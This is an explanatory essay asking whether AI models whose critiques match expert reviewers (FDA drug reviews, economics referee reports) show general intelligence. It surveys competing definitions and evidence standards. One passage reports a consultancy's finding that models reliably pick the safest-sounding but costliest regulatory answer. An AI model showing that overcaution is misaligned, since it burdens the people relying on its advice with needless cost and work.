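# Do AI Systems That Match Expert Reviewers Show General Intelligence?

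## The claim and the argument from expert review

Expert review is a specialist's written judgment of someone else's work: its flaws, how serious they are and what should follow. Drug regulators review applications, journals send manuscripts to referees, and funders do much the same with grant proposals. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, will now write a review of this kind for anyone who asks. Some people who have set such a review beside the experts' own report that the two match, and a few of them conclude that current AI has general intelligence, roughly competence across many kinds of mental task, new ones included. They usually add that it is intelligence of a non-human kind. (Researchers dispute the exact definition, and a good deal hangs on which one a person picks.)

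The following typical story is a composite with invented details. A small company has applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug, and the agency has sent a letter turning down the application in its present form. Someone at the company gives a model the main documents but not the letter, and asks for the critique an FDA reviewer would write. A few minutes later, the model produces a critique with three objections: the trial's main outcome measure may mean little to patients, too many people dropped out of one arm, and the manufacturing data cover too few batches. The first two objections are also in the letter.

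A similar real case comes from economics. On 24 February 2026 the economist John Cochrane described, in *Refine*, sending a draft booklet on inflation to Refine, an AI tool that comments on academic papers. He rated the comments as equal to the best he had received on any paper in his career, though not perfect. Arnold Kling, in *John Cochrane gets AI-pilled*, then asked an ordinary subscription model, Claude Opus 4.6, to referee the same booklet. Claude could fetch only the first four chapters, but its review still included a hard question about what evidence favours Cochrane's theory over its main rival if nobody can observe expected future budget surpluses and any run of data fits both theories. Kling thought this was as good as the specialised tool's comment on the same issue, and worthy of a diligent human referee.

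### What the model does and what the reviewer does

A language model starts out as a program for predicting text. Developers show it an enormous body of writing, have it guess each next word or piece of a word, and adjust the billions of numbers inside it to improve the guesses. George Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that this task sounds narrow but demands a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. For example, a program can better predict how a paragraph about blood thinners continues if it has some information about blood thinners.

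Developers then train the model further on tasks, rewarding answers that people rate highly or that a computer confirms are correct. Checking answers is easy in mathematics and programming but much harder for reviews, which have no answer key and on which good judges differ. When the user supplies a document, the model processes it along with the request and writes its critique piece by piece. Many models can also search the web while they work, so they may simply find the experts' review.

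A human reviewer reads the submission, checks it against the standards of the field, finds flaws, ranks them, recommends a decision and takes responsibility for it. The FDA reports its findings in a complete response letter. Under the regulation, as quoted by the D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, the agency describes all the specific deficiencies it found and, when possible, recommends what the applicant might do about them. In a March 2026 letter, the FDA (2026) told one applicant that it would not process a partial reply as a resubmission and that nobody could legally market the product before written approval.

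A model can produce text for every part of that job except the last. It can write "do not approve", but no one can hold it accountable if the advice is bad. This probably has nothing to do with intelligence, since signing a review makes the reviewer responsible for it but not more intelligent. It matters more for whether the model's output can replace the expert's work.

### The argument in four steps

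Stated in full, the argument from expert review runs:

1. When a person writes a good expert review, the work takes general intelligence.
2. The model's review is as good as the expert's.
3. Retrieval, generic criticism and luck do not explain why it is as good.
4. So the model has general intelligence, though of a non-human kind.

The conclusion does not follow from the first two steps alone, because machines often get the same results as people by simpler methods. A person needs schooling and attention to do long division, but a pocket calculator needs neither, and nobody thinks it has a general understanding of arithmetic. The argument therefore depends on ruling out simpler methods. It is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain all the evidence.

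Its defenders have a decent reply to the comparison with a calculator. Division is one procedure, while a drug review requires applying statistics, chemistry, clinical medicine and law to a submission nobody has seen before, and judging which issues matter most. It is hard to picture a narrow system doing all this. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues more broadly that mastering language makes an unlimited set of tasks possible. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived, because models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. His account also suggests one way in which their intelligence could be "non-human": people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, whereas he sees no clean separation between language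 and reasoning in a language model.

Each step needs its own evidence, and stories about impressive reviews bear mostly on step 2.

The claim that review takes general intelligence is about people, so its truth depends on how human reviewers work. Review requires less general intelligence than it seems to if reviewers get most of their findings from a checklist, such as whether the stability study is there and whether the applicant reported all the dropouts, but more if the findings that decide an application come from judging whether the evidence is adequate for its purpose.

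Judging whether the model's review is as good as the experts' requires measuring recall and precision on the same documents. Recall is the share of the experts' points that the model also raised, and precision is the share of the model's points that experts also raised or would judge correct. Both figures should be compared with how much two independent experts agree. Referees of the same paper often disagree, and it would be odd to require a model to agree with experts more than they agree with each other.

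Each rival explanation can be tested. Retrieval is possible because the answers may be public. Thomas Seoh, in *Sounds Right, Points Wrong*, an essay on AI and drug-development advice, recounts that the FDA kept its complete response letters generally confidential for decades but has published selected, redacted ones since 2025. A model may have seen a letter in training or may look it up, a problem known as contamination. Evaluators can address this by using submissions whose reviews came out after the model's training ended and switching off its search tool. Generic criticism means raising points that fit almost any submission, such as a small sample or a short follow-up. Evaluators can measure it by scoring the model's critique against a letter about a different drug. Testing the model on many submissions reduces the effect of luck.

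In Kling's example, Claude's objection is plainly specific to the booklet. It depends on a theorem in section 4.5 and would make no sense in a review of a paper on something else. But economists have made much the same objection to the theory for over twenty years, so the model could have learned it from them. Fitting an old objection to a new text takes some skill, but less than finding the objection in the first place.

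The inference to general intelligence then needs evidence from tasks other than reviewing. If the hypothesis is right, a model that reviews like an expert should also do well at other work, including work that human reviewers find easy. Great strength at some tasks and weakness at others would count against it. The phrase "non-human kind" fairly describes a system that plainly isn't built like a person, but a defender can also use it to excuse any failure, and then no failure would count as evidence. Someone who makes the argument seriously ought to name in advance some failures that would change their mind.

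### Who says so from use

Most public claims that AGI has arrived start from a person's experience with work other than expert review, but they make the same jump from performance to generality.

*AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both then two weeks old, were "minimum viable AGI". The writer judged them by four abilities he would have expected of AGI in 2018: thinking, including in novel ways; planning; achieving goals, including intermediate goals the system sets for itself; and meaningfully attempting most tasks a human can. He held that both models clearly had the first three. He thought the fourth was debatable, since neither model can make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed the software and machinery around the models more than the models themselves. His evidence was that he wrote code with these systems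 every day and could hand them more than he would expect a junior engineer to handle.

Commenters questioned the evidence. One pointed out that developers had designed the models for coding above all, and that their competence drops steeply elsewhere. Another, who was struggling to get a model to extract and reformat sections of books, suggested that the author was giving the model credit for work it had done with the help of a patient, skilled user. The author granted that he often filled in gaps for the model, and mentioned several hundred lines of standing instructions. When he remarked that readers mostly seemed to agree with him, someone replied that this was selection bias, because people who disagreed, including this commenter, had little reason to comment. The author took this well, saying that he wasn't trying to make a rigorous argument and that readers should treat the post as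 a report of his judgment. The models have improved a lot since February, so the complaint about book extraction may well be out of date, but the question of how much the user contributed still applies.

The claim reached a much larger audience on September 3, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Fortune (2026) reported that he tied the new era to computer use, meaning a model's ability to operate ordinary software, and said AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of in one big moment. He was even less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President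 Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one might cross most people's threshold.

Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without hedging, writing on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This financial interest doesn't make his claim false, but the lack of a definition of AGI is a bigger problem. Eva Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, recalls that Huang defined AGI in March as the ability to create a billion-dollar company but did not mention this benchmark in September. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no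 particular test or evidentiary threshold in either man's statement.

Some test results supported the excitement. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between moves. But the foundation that runs the test said it was not claiming AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age, said the puzzles measure how well a system adapts to something new, which is one of several parts of intelligence. A similar objection could be made to treating a skilled drug review as evidence of general intelligence.

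### What a personal report can support

Informal tests can be better evidence than a single story. In February 2025, Timothy B. Lee asked readers of the newsletter *Understanding AI* for hard questions from their own fields (*These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research*, 2025). Nineteen took part, including an antitrust lawyer, a mechanical engineer and a medical researcher. Lee sent each two unlabeled reports, one from OpenAI's Deep Research, a model that searches the web at length before it writes, and one from Google's product of the same name. Seven of the 19 rated OpenAI's report at or near the level of an experienced professional, and 16 preferred it to Google's.

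Lee's test reports the total number of participants, so a reader can see that 12 people did not give the top rating. Lee also hid the labels. But the test had no human-written report on the same question, so participants compared the model with their idea of a professional. They were also judging research reports, not reviews. The test is useful as history because it shows that some experts were already this impressed by systems that are now nearly two years old.

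Most personal reports omit the total number of attempts. Suppose a model matches an expert reviewer in only one attempt out of twenty. If 200 people each try it once, about ten will see it succeed, and the chance that at least one will is above 99.9%. If those ten write posts and few of the others do, a reader who sees only the posts would see much the same thing whether the model succeeded 5% of the time or 90%.

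Knowing the answer also distorts the comparison. A user who has read the FDA's letter can count a vague sentence about "insufficient justification for the dose" as matching the agency's precise objection. The same user may also unintentionally steer the AI by asking a follow-up question about dosing. Cochrane's case is stronger on this point, because he had no list to match against and knew his own booklet well enough to tell a sound comment from a silly one. But his comparison with the best comments of his career relied on memory and a single use of the tool. The finance scholar Jonathan Reuter (2025), discussing a different paper, found that the same tool's 22 comments were "all about the trees".

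People tend to report a model's matches and leave out its misses. Suppose the agency raised five objections and the model raised twenty points, four of which matched. People would report that the model found four out of five, a recall of 80%, but its precision is only 20% if every unmatched point counts as wrong. Some of the other sixteen may be good points the agency overlooked, while others might cause the company a year of needless work. Innolitics, a consultancy on medical-device software, put more than 1,200 questions of regulatory judgment to leading models and reports that they reliably chose the answer that sounds safest but costs most. The result is at least a count, but it needs care because the consultant's own opinion served as the answer key and the firm sells the advice in question.

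Users without expertise are in an even worse position to judge. Seoh, who also writes from the consultants' side, observes that good and bad output sound the same to them, and that a poor development strategy shows up years later in a failed trial rather than in an inspection finding. These users have no misses to report because they never learn of any.

Cochrane's testimony about one good case is enough to refute the claim that a language model can never write a useful expert critique. Measuring how often models succeed, and how they compare with the humans they might replace, requires a study that also records their failures. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, by the economists Tomas Havranek and Zuzana Irsova, covers 44 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) whose authors ranked three AI reports on their own paper by usefulness. Those who remembered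 the journal's referee report usually ranked it above all three AI reports, and never last.

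## Definitions of general intelligence and what each asks of a reviewer

Suppose a model's critiques of a series of drug applications match the FDA's letters about as closely as a second FDA reviewer's would, and the evaluators have ruled out retrieval, generic criticism and luck. Whether the model has general intelligence would still depend on the definition, and this achievement counts for much more under some of the main definitions than under others.

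Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to assess the broader claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychological testing, learning and graded levels of capability, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another judge might change some of the verdicts, but it seems unlikely that anyone would reach the same verdict under every definition.

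### The factor behind test scores

Psychologists gave "general intelligence" a technical meaning long before there were electronic computers. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. He explained this by a single common factor, g, that contributes to every score:

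score on a test = loading × g + specific part

Here g is the person's standing on the common factor, and the loading is how strongly the test depends on it. The specific part covers everything else that affects that one score, such as practice at this type of question. If the scores are in standard units and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Researchers measure the correlations across many people, then look for the loadings that fit them best.

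Many psychologists now use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human mental abilities built from about a century of such analyses. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes one version with g at the top, 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Researchers have long disputed whether g is a real thing in the mind. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small, unrelated abilities and some of these overlapped between tests.

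On Spearman's account, a drug review that matches an expert's is one score on one test. A high score can come from high general ability (g) or from high ability specific to that test, and one score isn't enough to tell which. Among people, skill at drug review probably correlates strongly with g, since people who become good at it have usually done well at many other hard things. This gives some support to the premise that the work takes general intelligence when a person does it. But the correlation describes differences among people, and researchers would have to check whether it also holds for language models.

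Researchers have begun to check for this kind of general intelligence by giving many models many different tests and seeing whether the scores rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued over general intelligence largely without consulting the literature on human testing, which already had a definition of it.

### Success across all environments

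Spearman's g also ranks people only against each other. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute measure that would work for humans, dogs, flies and robots alike. They argued that an IQ-style score makes little sense for machines, because some could be many orders of magnitude ahead of others and the population changes whenever the technology does. They condensed the informal definitions they had collected, some 70 in all, into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is:

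Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The terms are less forbidding than they look:

- π is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions, whether a person or a program.
- μ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A maze is one, and so is a chess opponent.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
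- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with a limit on total reward so that one generous environment can't swamp the rest.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, halving the weight with each extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

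An environment that contains a drug application and a competent judge of critiques has to include a great deal of chemistry, medicine and law, so its shortest program would be enormous and its weight practically zero. A model could match the regulator on every application ever filed and add less to its Υ than by learning to win one trivial game. Matching the regulator therefore matters only as a hint of what the model might do in other environments, and the formula doesn't measure how good a hint it is.

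Nobody can run the full test either, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the definition as purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The practical substitute is to place the model in many computer-generated environments without instructions and add up its scores.

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter treatment of the same idea, describes intelligence as coping with a range of possibilities that the agent can't wholly anticipate. The lack of instructions matters because an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn the rules before it can collect much reward. Learning therefore counts, but only through the reward it brings. The computer scientist Pei Wang instead defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge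 and resources. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares his definition with Legg and Hutter's.

### Learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet went further and made learning the whole of the definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can "buy" any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so the skill alone reveals little about the system. Intelligence, on his account, is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, it is an average over a range of tasks of:

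value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is what it then practises on. Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what that practice prepared the system for. If two systems reach the same level of skill at a task, the one that needed less prior knowledge and practice is more intelligent.

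Chollet argues that because nobody is born knowing chess, others can safely infer that a person who plays it well used general intelligence to learn it. The inference fails for a machine that reached the same level by another route. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. The same reasoning applies to drug review. A language model has read far more text than a person could in a lifetime, including a lot about clinical trials and regulation. On this definition, a model's review that matches an expert's is very weak evidence of general intelligence until someone knows how much preparation went into it.

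A better test would use an invented agency that licenses an unfamiliar product under unusual rules. An evaluator could give the agency's rulebook and ten past decisions to the model and to experienced reviewers from other fields, then compare how quickly their critiques improve as they see more decisions. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles apply a similar idea to games, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists exploration and goal-setting among the abilities the puzzles test.

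Other researchers share Chollet's emphasis on learning efficiency. Joscha Bach, who helped revive the ambition of general AI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have, yet learn much better than they do. But in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, though the speaker accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet's definition would also rank a quick learner that had so far learned nothing above a system that had learned every profession slowly and at huge expense. This is awkward because a drug company would readily choose the system that had learned the professions.

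### Doing most paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on the paid work a system can do, regardless of how it learned.

The matching drug review falls short of nearly every part of the charter's definition. The model matched the regulator but did not outperform it. It was also not very autonomous if a person chose the documents, wrote the request and discarded the bad drafts. Drug review is a tiny share of paid work, and the critique is only part of it, since reviewers also question applicants, ask for missing data and defend their recommendations to colleagues. The definition also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, the number of tasks or the wages paid for them.

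A test would have to cover whole jobs. Fletcher and Khan describe one from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who calls it the Economic Turing Test. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived once agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. For the drug reviewer, the test would be a long trial at the agency, using files as applicants submit them.

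Fletcher and Khan also report that, according to leaked documents, OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Profit is easy to measure, but it measures a company's success rather than an AI system's intelligence. Fletcher and Khan regard AI developers' published definitions as political instruments that direct attention to the abilities the developers sell. Aguilera Briones makes the milder point that a definition from an interested party is less suitable as a public standard.

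### Levels, faculties and a score out of 100

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI on two scales, performance and generality, instead of asking whether it is AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions. Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. Like the charter, the scheme judges a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it.

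*Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives thresholds for five levels of performance. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th, and a Virtuoso system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, the language models of about 2024 reached only Emerging AGI. The paper classes AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, as Virtuoso but narrow.

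A model that matches a typical drug reviewer would be Competent at that task, and one that beats nine reviewers in ten would be Expert. Neither result would establish its general level, which depends on its performance on most other tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists even spelling and grammar checkers as Expert Narrow AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in more than two grades, and propose five. On a finer scale, a model that could also review bridge designs and grant proposals would get credit for the extra breadth even if it could do nothing else.

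Musser makes the same distinction between breadth and level, describing a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. On this view, models were general well before they could match an expert at anything, so a good drug review isn't needed to show generality and shows only that their level has risen.

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with a scheme closer to psychology. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

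Under the protocol, evaluators first test the system on tasks that isolate each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. They then give the same tasks, with the same tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample on every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

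Drug review fits this protocol badly. It mixes reading, knowledge, reasoning and problem solving, so an evaluator can't tell which faculty produced a good critique. The comparison group is a bigger problem, because very few adults with a secondary education could review a drug application at all. A mediocre critique might therefore land in the 99th percentile, and that figure would mostly reflect how rare the training is. Burnell and colleagues treat tests of real work as a complement to their own, useful for deciding whether to deploy a system. To judge general intelligence, an evaluator would need both kinds of test, and Burnell and colleagues say good cognitive tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

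They also evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools. They admit this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If the AI drug reviewer may search the web, the people in the comparison may too, and the test no longer measures what either remembers.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and depth of mental ability of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence, weights each at 10%, and specifies tasks for each, many of them easy for people. It is the only prominent definition that comes with a total score for named models.

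| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

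These scores are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the published scores in November. Models have improved greatly since GPT-5, so 57% is a poor estimate of what the best models would score today.

A drug review that matched an expert's would add almost nothing to the total score, because GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and writing, and the general knowledge tasks cover what well-educated people commonly know. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised know-how with economic value, and drug regulation fits that description well. They also don't equate AGI with profit, because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

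The score of zero for long-term memory storage is more relevant to a reviewer. An application can go back and forth between company and agency for years, and a human reviewer remembers earlier disagreements, such as one about the dose. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers compensate for the missing memory by letting a model process huge amounts of text at once, a workaround they call a "capability contortion". This may be adequate for one critique of one application. An evaluator could test whether it substitutes for memory by correcting a model's mistake in one review, then checking in a new session weeks later whether the model repeats the mistake with another drug.

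In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) criticises the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still earns nine points towards its total for speed, and Reynolds asks whether anyone should call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging itself, because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Its alternative measure penalises imbalance and gives GPT-5 a score of about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that a model could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

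### Three choices behind the disagreement

The definitions differ in which humans they compare AI with. Burnell and colleagues use ordinary adults who finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, but a score of 100% requires mastery of everything tested, which probably few graduates have. Morris and colleagues use people skilled at each task, so the comparison group changes with the task, and a system rated only Competent on most tasks would do more than any single person can. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* collects several definitions, one of which requires all human cognitive skills at a level above the smartest humans. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the field, dismissed the comparison, telling Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

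An FDA letter typically draws on specialists in several fields, so a model that matches all of it has matched a team. This is impressive but not obviously evidence of general intelligence. Nearly everyone would fail to review a drug application, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, so expert review can't be a requirement for it. Expert review isn't sufficient either, if performance on other single tasks is a guide. Fletcher and Khan note that Google's search engine has been better than every human at recalling facts for at least a decade without anyone calling it AGI.

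The definitions differ on whether performance or learning counts. Under the charter and the levels of AGI, a system gets credit for what it can do now. For Chollet, a given performance shows less intelligence the more preparation went into it. The other definitions fall in between. Burnell and colleagues list learning as one of ten faculties and observe that many current systems learn only in training or from the text they are given. In the Hendrycks score, learning appears mainly as memory storage, worth ten points in a hundred. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the drug reviewer and still disagree about its intelligence, because one is judging the quality of the critique and the other is judging how the model came to write it.

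For a reviewer's employer, performance is a good enough answer unless the work changes. A new class of drug or a new kind of trial raises questions that old letters don't cover, and the reviewer's ability to learn then affects performance.

**Whether physical tasks count.** Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability adds to a system's generality but is no prerequisite. Burnell and colleagues list motor control under generation. Some researchers weigh the body much more heavily. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that gives half its weight to sensory and motor ability:

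generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

A program that is perfect at every cognitive task but has no senses or limbs gets 0.5. Similarly, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) maintains that systems without sensory and motor abilities lack the full human range. The weight of one half looks arbitrary, and it would produce a strange score for a paralysed person who reviews drug applications. But the physical world does matter to drug regulation, because the FDA inspects factories, and a model given only documents can't detect a dirty filling line unless somebody records it.

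### GPT-6 Astra against the proposed tests

In September 2026 the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra's results with earlier definitions and tests of general intelligence. Its list includes Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation; the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain; and DeepMind's levels of AGI. It also includes ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The Society started from the premise that AGI has no generally accepted empirical test. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test, because of the "general" in the name.

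The comparison has large gaps. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and it found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions. The available scores vary widely. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of very difficult mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't comparable because each test's designers decide how hard it is, so the differences don't establish that Astra's abilities are uneven. Without human scores on all three tests, nobody can say which result is furthest from human ability.

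The Society also says that abilities spread over several AI systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. For example, within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Outside experts had yet to check it when the Society wrote. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The same concern applies to expert review. If one model matches the drug regulator, a second referees economics papers and a third proves theorems, no single system has yet shown the breadth that the argument requires.

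### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the word "intelligence" from evaluation and measure generality directly. They report that a model's rank on the ARC puzzles is a poor guide to how much people like its answers or how well it does practical tasks. They then separate three assumptions that people tend to make together. "Generality" is the assumption that a system should do well across many tasks, "stability" that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability, and "realism" that an underlying property called intelligence produces the results. They keep only generality, which in its basic form is an average:

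generality of model M = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's success on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q describes how often each task comes up.

A thought experiment about robots is meant to show that the other two assumptions are unnecessary. Three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot in all three sports and succeeds. The second trains it only in handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and never finds one, because the sports make incompatible demands. But this last result is an assumption of the thought experiment. Among human athletes, fitness and coordination help in all three sports, and Spearman and Thomson disagreed about whether something similar holds for mental tasks.

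Dhar and colleagues recognise that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty, measure how widely a model's successes spread along the difficulty scale, and define generality as one divided by that spread. Applying this definition to the drug reviewer would require testing it on much more than the critique. The tasks would range from checking that the patient numbers in two tables agree to judging whether the main outcome measure matters to patients, and would include many unrelated to reviewing. A model that handled the hard judgments but made mistakes on the tables would have a wide spread and therefore a low generality score.

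However, the spread formula can give a more capable model a lower generality score. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 1, another solves every task up to difficulty 2, and neither solves anything harder, the second scores only about 35% as high as the first because its successes cover a wider range of difficulty. The score is therefore usable only alongside a separate measure of capability.

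Their case for testing on many tasks is stronger. They extend a result from learning theory to argue that testing on n tasks tightens the bound on a model's error across the whole environment by a factor of about √n, or tenfold for a hundred tasks. This assumes the tasks are drawn at random from Q. A hundred drug applications are at best a random sample of drug applications, so success on them supports a prediction about the next application but is little evidence of how the model would handle a tax return.

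Someone also has to choose Q, the mix of tasks. A model that matches expert reviewers will look very general if Q is mostly written analysis, but not if Q includes cooking and childcare in proportion to the hours people spend on them. People who disagree about what intelligence is will still disagree about which tasks to sample, but because the list is written down, critics can object to particular items.

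## Model critiques compared with a drug regulator's findings

An evaluator could in principle test whether a model reviews drugs as well as experts do by giving it a drug application and comparing its objections with the FDA's. The FDA explains its refusals in letters, many of which it has published since July 2025. The comparison is difficult, partly because of how the agency arrives at a refusal.

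### From application to refusal letter

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States submits a New Drug Application, or a Biologics License Application for products such as vaccines, antibodies and gene therapies. The application contains trial reports, data on individual patients, animal studies, a proposed label and details of how the company makes the product. The review usually takes six months to a year.

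A team reviews the drug application. A physician judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and a statistician checks the analyses, often by rerunning them on the patient data. A toxicologist reads the animal studies, and a clinical pharmacologist looks at the dose and how the body absorbs and clears the drug. Chemists and other product-quality specialists examine the manufacturing, while inspectors visit factories and sometimes the clinics that ran the trials. Reviewers can send the company questions during the review. On a hard case, the agency may ask a committee of outside experts to vote, though it doesn't have to follow the vote. A senior official then weighs the separate reviews and signs the decision.

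If the official refuses the application, the company gets a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. Most letters concern safety and efficacy, manufacturing, or bioequivalence (whether a product delivers the same amount of drug into the blood as an existing one).

The FDA's first release contained more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024, all about products the agency later approved. In September 2025, the FDA added 89 letters about products it had not approved. Its *Complete Response Letters* database now holds both kinds, and the agency adds new letters after blacking out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

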